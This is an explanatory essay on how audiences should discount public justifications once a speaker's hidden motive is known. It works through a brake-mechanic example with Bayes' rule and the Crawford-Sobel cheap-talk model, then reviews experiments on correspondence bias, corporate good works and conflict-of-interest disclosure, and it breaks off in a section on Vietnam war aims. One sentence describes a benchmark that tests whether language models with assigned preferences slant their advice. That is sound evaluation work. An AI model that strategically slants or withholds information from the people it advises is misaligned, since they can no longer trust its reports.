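# How audiences discount public justifications once the speaker's real motive is known

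## What a stated reason tells a listener, and what a hidden motive removes

A stated reason is the justification a speaker gives in public for an act or proposal. The operative motive is the consideration that did most to bring about that act or proposal. The two are often the same. When they differ and a listener finds out, she usually discounts the speaker's words, meaning that she gives them less weight as evidence than she did before. Audiences have discounted governments' reasons for going to war, cigarette makers' statements about health, and AI companies' warnings about the technology they build and sell. There are fairly definite answers to how large the discount should be and what it should apply to, and a simple example can show most of them.

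A driver takes her car in for an oil change. The mechanic says that the front brake pads have worn thin and that she should let him replace them today for her own safety. She later learns that the garage pays its mechanics a bonus for every brake job. The mechanic's stated reason was her safety, but his real motive may have been the bonus. What should she now think about her brakes?

How much a hidden motive removes depends on how the listener was using the stated reason. Consider a mechanic who tells a customer that she needs new brake pads for her safety, when the garage also pays him a bonus for brake work. Part of what he told her was an argument that the pads need replacing because they measure two millimetres and the maker's manual sets a minimum safe thickness of three. She can check that herself with the manual and a ruler. If the wheel is already back on, though, she has only his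 word for the two millimetres, which makes that claim testimony. She could also use his stated reason to predict his conduct. A mechanic who cares about her safety will tell her next year that her brakes are fine if they are, and he will keep recommending necessary brake work after the garage cancels the bonus.

Learning about the bonus does not affect the mechanic's argument. It may make his testimony less credible, and she has to work out whether to discount none of it, some of it or all of it. The forecast suffers most, because his stated reason predicts what he will do when circumstances change only to the extent that it actually motivated him.

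### Arguments and the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim or an argument because of where it came from. Pads two millimetres thick are too thin under a three-millimetre rule, whether or not the person who measured them is honest. "He wants the bonus, so the rule must be wrong" is a bad inference because an argument's strength depends on how well its premises support its conclusion, and the speaker's motives are not among the premises.

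People who call it a fallacy to cite a speaker's motive often overlook that the charge applies to arguments, not to testimony. A lawyer who asks an expert witness about his fee, for example, commits no fallacy. Similarly, when the driver takes the mechanic's word for the two millimetres, she assumes that he would not report that figure unless he had found it, and evidence about his incentives bears directly on that assumption.

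Most public justifications combine reasoning that listeners can check with claims they must take on trust. When a company asks for a new rule and cites its own unpublished tests, for example, anyone can judge whether the test results would support the rule, but only the company can confirm the results. A listener who learns of the company's motive can sensibly discount the reported results without discounting the reasoning.

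A speaker may also choose his facts. Everything he says can be true and checkable while the facts he leaves out point the other way. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into two families, and in one of them speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, illustrates that family with a pianist. By playing her best, she can prove that she is at least that skilled, but she cannot prove that she is no better, since the audience may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. Suppose that every pianist wants the audience to think she is as good as possible, and that the audience knows this. The best pianist plays. The second best then gains nothing by staying silent with the rest, so she plays too. The same reasoning applies to each pianist in turn, until only the worst has nothing to gain by playing.

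In that setting a known motive helps the listener. If the mechanic badly wants the brake job and could have shown her the worn pad, his failure to do so is informative. Sobel adds that the result holds only if speaker and listener rank the possible facts in the same order, from worse to better. The listener must also know that the speaker had the proof and was free to show it. Governments that plead secrecy and firms that plead commercial confidence are claiming that they are not free to show it, sometimes truthfully, and a listener who cannot tell whether the plea is honest cannot infer much from the silence.

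People can also use motives to decide which arguments to check without committing the fallacy. Nobody has time to check every argument, and a known bonus is a fair reason to check this claim before others. The thickness still has to be measured with a ruler.

### Testimony and Bayes' rule

Suppose that the driver, before the mechanic opens his mouth, puts the chance that her brakes are dangerous at 30%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, needs only two more numbers: *p*, the chance that this speaker would give the warning if it were true, and *q*, the chance that he would give it if it were false. Her belief after the warning should then be

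0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 0.7*q*).

Suppose a sincere mechanic warns 90% of the owners whose brakes are dangerous and mistakenly warns 10% of the owners whose brakes are sound. Out of 1,000 cars like hers, 300 have dangerous brakes, and he warns 270 of those owners. He also warns 70 of the 700 owners whose brakes are sound. So 270 of his 340 warnings are correct, and her belief that her brakes are dangerous should rise to about 79%.

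Now suppose the mechanic sells brake jobs to nearly everybody and gives the warning 90% of the time, whether the brakes are dangerous or sound. He warns 270 owners with dangerous brakes and 630 with sound ones. Of those 900 warnings, 270 are correct, or 30%, so hearing the warning doesn't change her original estimate.

Usually she will not know which man she is dealing with. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the chance of a warning is still 90% when the brakes are dangerous and averages 50% when they are sound. A warning then raises her belief that the brakes are dangerous to about 44%.

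Another mechanic may have a reason to keep quiet, for example because his garage sold her the car under warranty and would have to pay for the new brakes. If he warns only 40% of the owners who need new brakes and 2% of those who don't, 120 of his 134 warnings are correct, and after hearing one she should be about 90% sure that she needs them. His warning is a statement against interest, one that puts the speaker at a disadvantage. It should persuade her more than the sincere mechanic's warning does, even though he fails to warn most of the owners in danger.

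| Speaker | Warns if brakes are dangerous | Warns if brakes are sound | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Sells to nearly everybody | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| One or the other, equally likely | 90% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Has a reason to stay silent | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

A motivated statement is at worst no evidence for its claim, rather than evidence against it. A driver who hears about the bonus and concludes that her brakes must be fine has let her belief in the danger fall below 30%, though nothing she has learned supports that. A warning is evidence against the danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when it is false than when it is true. Similarly, if a bank announces that its deposits are safe mainly in weeks when depositors have begun to doubt it, the announcement gives them reason to worry. But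 this is a special pattern, and a listener needs more than a motive to infer it.

How much a recommendation tells the listener depends on the ratio of *p* to *q*: nine to one for the sincere mechanic, one to one for the man who sells to everybody, and twenty to one for the reluctant one. A motive matters only if it changes that ratio, and it may not. The mechanic may want his bonus very much and still recommend new pads only to people who need them, because an inspector makes spot checks or because he has scruples. Sobel gives the example of the framed degree on a doctor's wall. Hanging it there serves the doctor's interest, but patients can reasonably believe it because the penalties for misrepresenting credentials are large. Conversely, a mechanic with no bonus who sincerely thinks every car is dangerous will warn nine owners in ten whatever the state of their brakes, and his warning is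 no more informative than that of the man who sells to everybody.

It would therefore help the driver to know whether the mechanic would have said the same thing without the bonus. Knowing that the bonus exists only partly answers that question. Better evidence would be how many customers this mechanic has told that their brakes were fine.

### How much talk survives a known difference of interest

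The mechanic who sells to everybody is an extreme case. More often, the speaker wants roughly what the listener wants, but somewhat more of it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this situation. The textbook version of the model, the uniform-quadratic case, is simple enough to work by hand.

The speaker observes a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, which can stand for how much repair the car needs. The listener cannot see *θ*. She hears a message, which the speaker loses nothing by sending, and then chooses an action *a*, the amount of work to pay for. She wants *a* to equal *θ* and loses (*a* − *θ*)². He wants *a* to exceed *θ* by a fixed amount *b*, his bias, and loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)². Both know *b*.

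The speaker cannot remain completely honest under these terms, because if the listener acted on whatever figure he reported, he would add *b* to the truth and get exactly the action he wanted. The lecturer in an autumn 2025 economics class on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a political example in which an adviser who favours intervention tells the president that the conflict is very serious instead of stating his preference.

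Vaguer messages can survive, however. Let the speaker report only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value *t*. On hearing "low" the listener knows that the state lies between 0 and *t* and chooses the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "high" she chooses (1 + *t*)/2. For the speaker to have no reason to misreport, a speaker whose state falls exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two actions, which means that his own favourite action, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them:

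*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], and so *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3. The listener responds to "low" with an action of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A speaker who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. Speakers who see a lower value prefer the response to "low", and those who see a higher value prefer the response to "high", so they report honestly, although the report only tells the listener which side of the line the value is on.

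The same condition applies at each dividing line when there are more messages, and it makes every interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* messages the shortest interval has length (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*. That has to be positive, so the number of messages a listener can distinguish is at most the largest *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.1 the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so at most two messages are possible. A bias of 0.01 allows seven. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) lists the thresholds at which a rising bias rules out each message, with the fourth lost at 1/24, the third at 1/12 and the second at 1/4. Above 0.25 only what game theorists call babbling remains, which is talk that bears no relation to the facts and that the listener rightly ignores. (Crawford and Sobel's original proof that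 such divided equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, but *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired it and confirmed the theorem.) *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models whose assigned preferences differ from the listener's, uses the limit on messages as a yardstick. A model that draws substantially more distinctions than the formula permits is revealing more than any equilibrium of the game allows.

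With no advice, the listener would always choose 0.5. By Jain and Roy's error formula, the two-message conversation at *b* = 0.1 removes 63% of the average squared error from that choice. At *b* = 0.2 she can still distinguish two messages, but the dividing line between them has moved down to 0.1 and the reduction is only 27%. A listener who ignores everything a mildly biased speaker tells her is therefore discounting far too much.

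The intervals are also unequal. At *b* = 0.1, a listener who hears "low" knows the state is in the bottom three tenths of the scale, while one who hears "high" knows only that it is somewhere in the other seven. A speaker known to favour more repair therefore conveys most when he recommends little. Similarly, the reluctant mechanic's warning persuaded because he was speaking against his own leaning.

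The speaker gains nothing on average from a bias that everyone knows about. The listener allows for the slant in what she hears, so her average action is 0.5 whatever *b* is. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that both parties prefer the more informative conversation in the quadratic case, so the speaker's bias hurts him as well as the listener.

Babbling is always an equilibrium, however small the speaker's bias. If the listener ignores the speaker, he has no reason to make his words match the facts, and if they don't match, she is right to ignore him. Sobel notes that this can happen even when their interests are identical. Total disbelief can therefore persist even when the speaker has something to tell.

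A speaker who is biased on one question may still be credible on another. Wolitzky works through an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller does not care which. The seller can credibly say which good is better, but not that both are excellent, because he would say that whether or not it was true. In their example, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. Similarly, a mechanic who earns the same bonus on brakes and tyres is a poor guide to whether the car needs work but a decent guide to which job to do first. Wolitzky observes that the example is somewhat fragile, because if the seller has even a slight private preference between the goods, his messages may reflect that preference instead of the facts.

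A speaker's bias can also change with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's model, a manager knows the local conditions for a new product line and wants a larger division than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. Her account of those conditions loses credibility after good news about the market and regains it after bad news, even though her knowledge stays the same. Listeners should therefore adjust the discount to the circumstances of each statement rather than apply it permanently to the speaker.

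All of this assumes that the listener knows *b*. A hidden motive is a *b* that she does not know about. While she trusts him completely, the speaker reports *θ* + *b* and she acts on it. Once she learns that *b* was 0.1, she can subtract 0.1 from each of his old reports and recover the truth, except near the top of the scale, where he had no room left to exaggerate. The same subtraction fails for his next report, because he will expect it and add more. After exposure, his reports can tell her only whether the truth is "low" or "high". In real cases, she seldom learns the size of the bias so exactly.

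Full disclosure of a speaker's motives is not always best for listeners. Jain and Roy cite work by Morgan and Stocken, by Li, and by Li and Madarász in which the listener can do better when the speaker's bias is uncertain or undisclosed.

### Sincerity, truth and the speaker's next move

So far the driver has been asking about her brakes, but she may also want to know why the mechanic said what he did. The usual starting point for that question is the discounting principle from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, proposed that an observer gives one cause of an effect a smaller role when other possible causes are also present. Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, described numerous studies as supporting the principle, though laboratory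 findings on how people judge a speaker with a motive are more mixed. The principle is about discounting a possible cause of the mechanic's statement, such as concern for the customer, and discounting the statement itself is a separate step.

To see how far she should discount concern for safety as a cause, suppose that on any given day it has an even chance of influencing this mechanic, that the bonus independently has an even chance too, and that either motive alone is enough to make him recommend new brakes. His recommendation rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, the one in which neither motive was at work. Concern for safety is present in two of the remaining three, so she should think him concerned with probability 67%. When she learns that the bonus was at work, only two combinations are left, and concern is present in one of them. The probability drops to 50%, which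 is what it was before he spoke, so his recommendation no longer gives her any evidence about whether he cares about her safety, including evidence that he doesn't.

So even after the discovery, the mechanic may still have had mixed motives, with the stated reason and self-interest both playing a real part in his decision. To show that the stated reason was a pretext, meaning that it played little or no part, she would need more evidence, such as proof that he never looked at the pads or a note written the evening before about how many brake jobs he still had to sell. American courts look for this kind of evidence when they have to decide whether an official's reason was a pretext.

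Whether a speaker is sincere and whether what he says is true are separate questions, and evidence on one can be very weak evidence on the other. The mechanic may believe what he says about the pads and mislead her only about why he brings them up. He may also be lying about having measured them and still be right about their condition by luck. A mechanic with no bonus may be honestly mistaken.

The earlier figures show that whether a warning is true and whether the speaker is sincere are only loosely related. The driver first thought the mechanic was equally likely to be sincere or a salesman who sells to nearly everybody. Of 1,000 customers, the sincere mechanic warns 340 and the salesman 900, so the warning should raise her suspicion that she met the salesman from 50% to about 73%. She then has a second garage take the wheel off and check. If the pads are sound, her suspicion should rise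 to 90%. If they are dangerous, it should fall only to 50%, because either man would have warned her nine times in ten in that case, so a true warning does not establish that the mechanic was sincere. If she had instead discovered that he was certainly the salesman, her belief that the brakes were dangerous would have returned to 30% and stayed there until someone inspected them.

To predict what the mechanic will do, the customer needs to know whether his stated reason is his real one, and knowing only that the statement is true helps her little. A mechanic who cares about safety and one who wants the bonus act alike as long as the work that keeps her safe also earns the bonus. They act differently when it doesn't, such as when the garage cancels the bonus or moves it to tyres, or when a free recall repair would protect the customer but earn the mechanic nothing. What he does in those cases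 is better evidence of his motive than any assurance he can give.

When no such occasion arises, a speaker can sometimes create one by sending a costly signal, an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean what he said. Sobel's standard illustration is Spence's model of education, in which an able worker gets more schooling than a less able one because he finds it easier, so an employer who cannot observe ability can infer it from schooling. The signal depends on this difference between the workers, and the employer learns nothing from schooling that the less able one would also find worthwhile, however much it costs. The mechanic sends a costly signal when he offers to refund the price of the pads if a second garage finds the old ones sound. The offer costs him little if he measured the pads honestly, but a great deal if he sells brakes to everyone.

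## Experiments on listeners who suspect a motive

The figures for the mechanic show how a listener should revise her beliefs if she reasons well. Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have run experiments to test whether people do reason that way. The results look inconsistent because the experiments measured different things. Most asked participants what they thought of the speaker, or whether he believed his own words. Only a few measured how much participants relied on what he told them.

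### Essays written to order

In 1967 Ned Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays that either supported or opposed Fidel Castro. Some readers learned that the writer had chosen his own side, and others that his debate coach had chosen it for him. According to Gilbert and Malone's *The Correspondence Bias* (1995), readers who knew about the coach drew much weaker conclusions about the writer's opinion than the others did, but they still thought that a student told to defend Castro was to some degree on Castro's side. Jones and Harris had expected these readers to conclude nothing about the writer's opinion.

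Psychologists call this tendency the correspondence bias, because observers assume a disposition that corresponds to the behaviour even when the circumstances alone would explain it. Researchers have reproduced it many times, and Gilbert and Malone report that the repetitions ruled out some of the more obvious explanations, such as readers misunderstanding the instructions.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, dispute the usual reading that these observers make too little allowance for outside pressure. They argue that an order fully explains an essay only if everybody obeys orders. They cite a 1980 experiment by Sherman in which fewer than 70% of students told to write an essay supporting a controversial school policy did so. Suppose that half of all students like Castro, and that 95% of those students but only 45% of the rest would write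 a pro-Castro essay if told to. Overall compliance is then 70%, and a reader of such an essay should put the chance that its writer likes Castro at 68%. If nobody refused, the chance would stay at 50%.

Their model adds the pressure of the situation to the person's own inclination, measuring both in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the person acts to the chance that they don't). In their example, a museum visitor passes a donation jar. A fairly generous visitor, with an inclination of 1, donates 73% of the time when nobody is looking. A watchful attendant adds 1.5 and raises that to 92%. By the same formula, a visitor with an inclination of −1 goes from 27% to 62%. The generous visitor is 2.7 times as likely to donate as the other visitor when nobody is looking, but only 1.5 times as likely when the attendant is there. A donation made in front of the attendant is therefore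 weaker evidence of generosity, but still some evidence.

Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment in 1995 and also asked participants how likely supporters and opponents were to write the essay, with and without instructions to do so. The participants' conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates. Jones and Harris's readers may therefore have discounted the essay by the right amount, given what they believed about students and debate coaches.

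Readers judge a person differently when they suspect a motive than when they know he was following instructions. Fein, Hilton and Miller (1990) found that participants who knew a man had acted on instructions still took his behaviour as a sign of what he was really like. Participants who had reason to suspect that he was ingratiating himself, or trying to get out of a job he didn't want, resisted that conclusion. A third study ruled out the explanation that suspicious people are simply unwilling to judge anyone's character. Later experiments by Fein (1996) had similar results.

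Probability alone does not easily explain this. An order puts at least as much pressure on a writer as a wish to please does, so it should weaken the inference about the writer's opinion at least as much, unless readers think that someone writing to please is less likely to hold back than someone under orders. Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz (2006), in *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations*, attribute the difference to extra thought, because someone who suspects an ulterior motive begins to consider several explanations for the same act. If that carries over to public life, an audience may assume that a spokesman half believes the line his employer gave him until it suspects that he is after a promotion. Neither judgement bears on whether the line is true, and Jones and Harris asked their readers only about the writer's opinion of Castro.

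### Speaking against one's interest

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. Participants read the views of either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

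Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) separated two reasons a listener may expect a slant. A speaker has a knowledge bias if his background has shown him only one side of the question, and a reporting bias if he is unwilling to tell this audience what he knows. A mechanic who sincerely thinks every car is dangerous has a knowledge bias, while one who sells brakes even to customers he knows don't need them has a reporting bias. Participants read a speech about an industrial pollution dispute, and it persuaded them more when it contradicted what the speaker's background or audience had led them to expect.

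McGraw, Lodge and Jones (2002) studied situations in which a politician tells an audience what it wants to hear and listeners may suspect him of pandering. If he would have said the same thing to that audience whatever he believed, his speech is not evidence of his beliefs, though his proposal may still be good.

When listeners judge a statement by whether it serves the speaker's interest, their judgment is only as reliable as their idea of what the speaker wants. A criminal who asks for stronger courts is speaking against his interest if he expects to be tried in them, but not if he expects them to lock up his rivals.

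### Firms that admit what they gain

People know that companies want to make money, so they can suspect a profit motive behind any company's good works. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, Forehand and Grier (2003) investigated whether people object to that motive or to the company's silence about it. They had 160 students at a West Coast university read about good works by four unnamed companies, which sold baby food, software, athletic clothing and health insurance.

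In *Coming Clean*, Coppock (2003) describes the case of a software company that urged its employees to tutor for Project Compute, a scheme to fight computer illiteracy, and offered to pay them for their time. In one version the company said only that it hoped to relieve a major social problem, while in another it admitted that it hoped to "simultaneously expand the market for the company's software products". Forehand and Grier also varied how obvious the commercial benefit was. The students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company on seven-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

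Students gave the lowest ratings to companies that claimed purely public-spirited motives when the benefit to the company was obvious. Companies that admitted an equally obvious benefit did not seem to suffer for it. Failing to admit the benefit lowered ratings most when students thought about the reasons for the programme before they rated the company. Dislike of self-interest cannot explain the difference, because the company stood to gain as much in either version. *The Perception of Deception*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes Grier, who blamed the impression of deceit in what a company says about its good works, rather than the good works themselves.

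This penalty is reasonable as a judgement of the company's candour. A firm that leaves out an obvious benefit to itself may also leave out things listeners can't see, so they should put less trust in claims that only the firm can confirm. But they shouldn't think less of the tutoring, because people learn to use computers just as well from a company that hopes to sell them software.

Forehand and Grier also found an exception among students who had not noticed on their own how the company benefited. These students rated a company lower if it mentioned the profit motive than if it didn't, though MIT Sloan Management Review describes the difference as marginal. A company therefore has some reason to admit what its audience has already noticed and hide the rest. The students rated companies on what they had just read, so the experiment doesn't show what a company loses if it hides a benefit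 and somebody reveals it later.

Good works can even leave a company with a worse reputation than doing nothing would. Yoon and colleagues gave 128 undergraduates a description of Zenet, an invented Belgian cigarette maker. A control group rated the company from the description alone. The other students also read that Zenet supported either cancer organisations or environmental ones, and they learned this from either a company advertisement or an independent body that monitors corporate conduct. A second experiment, with 124 students, used Exxon and replaced the monitoring body with a newspaper article. Exxon was described to the students as the worst oil company on environmental responsibility, so in that experiment the environment was the cause that clashed with the company's business.

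| What students read about the company's good works | Zenet, average rating (1 to 7) | Exxon, average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| Cause clashes with the business, company advertisement | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| Cause clashes with the business, independent source | 3.45 | 3.12 |
| Unrelated cause, company advertisement | 3.46 | 3.61 |
| Unrelated cause, independent source | 4.38 | 5.13 |

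The companies lost about a point when they advertised their donations to a cause that their own products harmed. An independent report of the same donations made no significant difference, so the loss didn't come merely from reminding students of cancer or oil spills.

In the mechanic's case, a self-interested statement could at worst leave the listener where she started, but these students ended up with a lower opinion of the company than they started with. They may have had good reason, since a cigarette maker that chooses to advertise its cancer donations while it goes on selling cigarettes reveals something about its priorities. Yoon and colleagues reason that a company that cared about the cause would presumably change its business. In a third experiment, they found that a company could avoid the backfire by spending more on the cause than on advertising its support. Donations that few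 people hear about do little for a company that wants only publicity, so they are better evidence of concern than the advertisement is.

In 2015 de Vries and colleagues reported that people suspected an oil company of more greenwashing (presenting itself as greener than it is) when it gave an environmental reason for investing in carbon capture than when it said it was investing for profit. Their three experiments had 157 participants in total after exclusions. In the second, which had 46, suspicion averaged 4.96 out of 7 for the environmental reason and 3.65 for profit.

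Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad (2024), in *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, repeated that second experiment in Norway as part of a preregistered study of 516 people. Suspicion averaged 4.30 for the environmental reason and 4.41 for profit, a small and statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction from the original. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. They suggest that the Dutch participants may have been more sensitive to the stated reason because carbon capture was publicly controversial in the Netherlands when de Vries's team collected its data in 2010.

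Løhre and colleagues' participants clearly had the company's benefit in mind, although the study was not designed to replicate Forehand and Grier and did not vary how obvious that benefit was. Whatever reason the company gave, participants' agreement with statements such as that it was after publicity averaged about 5 out of 7. On Forehand and Grier's account, giving a purely environmental reason should then have hurt participants' opinion of the company, but Løhre and colleagues found no sign of that. Participants liked the company least when it said it was acting for profit. They liked it about as well when it gave both reasons as when it gave only the environmental one, so admitting a profit motive seemed to do no harm as long as the company also gave an environmental reason.

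People can hold a benefit against a company even when nobody conceals it. Løhre and colleagues describe work by Makov and Newman (2016), whose participants judged environmental initiatives more harshly when the company also profited from them. Their study used companies with greener reputations, such as the clothing brand Patagonia, and people may expect purer motives from those companies than from an oil company.

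### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

An experimenter cannot tell from people's opinion of a speaker how much they rely on what he tells them. Measuring reliance requires a question with a known answer and an adviser with a reason to misstate it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes that experiment in detail along with a later one on house prices.

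In the coin experiment, 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University were either advisers or estimators, and the estimators judged the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and had the adviser's written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for an accurate estimate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one condition a bold note under the suggestion disclosed this conflict of interest, and in another the conflict was not disclosed.

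The house-price experiment had 261 participants. Advisers saw recent sale prices and tax assessments that the estimators did not have. Each estimator normally had the same adviser for four Pittsburgh houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

| | Adviser's private estimate | Advice given | Listener's estimate | Listener's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins (true average $18.16)** | | | | |
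| Adviser paid for accuracy | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $1.64 |
| Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $1.59 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $1.25 |
| **Houses (true average about $190,400)** | | | | |
| Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | $200,529 | $204,640 | $203,835 | $1.86 |
| Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | $203,205 | $236,138 | $221,209 | $1.37 |
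| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | $203,939 | $255,394 | $229,605 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. In the experiment on house prices, advisers whose conflict was not disclosed suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates, and listeners took off about $11,000. Those who disclosed it went about $52,000 above, and listeners took off about $26,000. Disclosure helped listeners remove about half of the exaggeration instead of about a third, but the amount left grew from roughly $20,000 to $26,000, and listeners' pay fell by more than a third, a statistically significant drop.

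The coin results are harder to interpret because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed a listener closer to the truth. Listeners who knew about the conflict estimated $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true figure. But their individual guesses were so scattered that their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for listeners who didn't know. They also discounted the advice more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The house-price experiment was a better test because its participants had a fairly good idea of the true values.

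Cain gives two reasons why disclosure might make an adviser exaggerate more. The adviser may want to offset the discount he expects, or he may feel morally free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker would also exaggerate if he thought the listener would believe him, but the listener knows this and allows for it in full.

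Cain's listeners may have discounted too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once heard. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to guess too high, and others read that he wanted them to guess too low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

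*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide out of the adviser's sight. This pressure should matter less for a government or company statement, which most people hear at a distance and can ignore without offending anyone.

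Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Koch and Schmidt reported less biased advice when listeners got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that disclosure helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped where professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt told advisers a very narrow range containing the true value, so feedback often exposed advice outside that range as a lie. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener only had to choose the sanction, and the system then punished every adviser who had given bad advice.

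Cain ran the original experiments, so he has a stake in this dispute, but readers can check his reply against the designs of the studies he criticises. His reply still leaves the two sides agreeing on a good deal. Disclosure helps when listeners can find out afterwards that the adviser lied. It helps much less when the adviser can plausibly claim to have meant well, or honestly believes the advice that suits him. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

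In Cain's experiments, the advisers knew about the disclosure before they gave their advice, so they could exaggerate in anticipation. A speaker whose motive comes out after he has spoken had no such chance, so exposure should add bias only to what he says next. Listeners may still discount his earlier statements too little.

### Mismatch and self-interest

The students in Yoon and colleagues' study assumed that each company wanted a better image, rating the likelihood of that motive at about 6.6 out of 7 whatever the cause and whoever reported it. Their ratings of the company still varied with how sincere they thought it was about the cause, which suggests that they didn't simply mark it down for having something to gain. This fits Forehand and Grier's result, in which an obvious benefit hurt the company only when its stated reason left that benefit out. The order of Yoon's questions weakens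 the evidence somewhat. Students rated the company before they judged its sincerity, so those who already disliked it may have called it insincere for that reason.

The Norwegian results suggest that people do not always penalise a mismatch between the stated reason and the motive they suspect. They may need something that prompts them to compare the two. Students in Forehand and Grier's study reacted most strongly when they had first thought about the company's reasons, and those in Yoon's study reacted to an advertisement in which a cigarette maker presented itself as opposed to cancer.

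Admitting an interest may protect the speaker more than the listener. In Forehand and Grier's experiments, companies kept their good reputation by mentioning a benefit to themselves that students could already see, while listeners in Cain's experiment earned less after a similar admission. A listener who thinks better of an adviser for being candid still has to decide how much to subtract from the adviser's estimate.

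Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and even in the Norwegian study, which recruited more widely, almost three quarters were between 18 and 30. Forehand and Grier's companies had no names, and Zenet did not exist, so participants had no history with them or reason to defend them, unlike a voter judging a president she helped to elect. The results for Exxon resembled those for Zenet, which suggests that the backfire can happen to a famous company, but the researchers had supplied Exxon's bad record and told the students afterwards that it was incorrect. Mistakes in the advice experiments cost a few dollars at most.

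In the company and advice experiments, participants who learned of the second motive did so in the same session as they learned the stated reason. The experiments did not test how people respond when they discover a government's or a company's real motive years later, by which time they may have voted, enlisted or bought the product because of the stated reason.

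## Official war aims in Vietnam and Iraq

On 13 June 1971, The New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had copied. More than 50,000 American servicemen had died in Vietnam by then. Their families could now read what officials had told one another in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson sent ground troops to fight. People still disagree about the real motive for the United States' 2003 invasion of Iraq.

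### McNaughton's percentages

In a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April 1965, Johnson said the United States wanted nothing for itself in the war, only that the people of South Vietnam should be free to run their country in their own way. Two weeks earlier, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, had drafted a plan for his superior, Robert McNamara. In this first draft, which Hostos Community College reproduces as *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965), McNaughton gave 70% of the weight among American aims to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)", 20% to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbours out of Chinese hands, and 10% to "a better, freer way of life" for the South Vietnamese.

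McNaughton added that the aim was not to "help a friend", although the United States would find it hard to stay if the South Vietnamese asked it to leave. Yet he listed showing the world "the lengths to which US will go for a friend" among the purposes of bombing North Vietnam. He cared less about helping South Vietnam than about what other countries would conclude about the United States.

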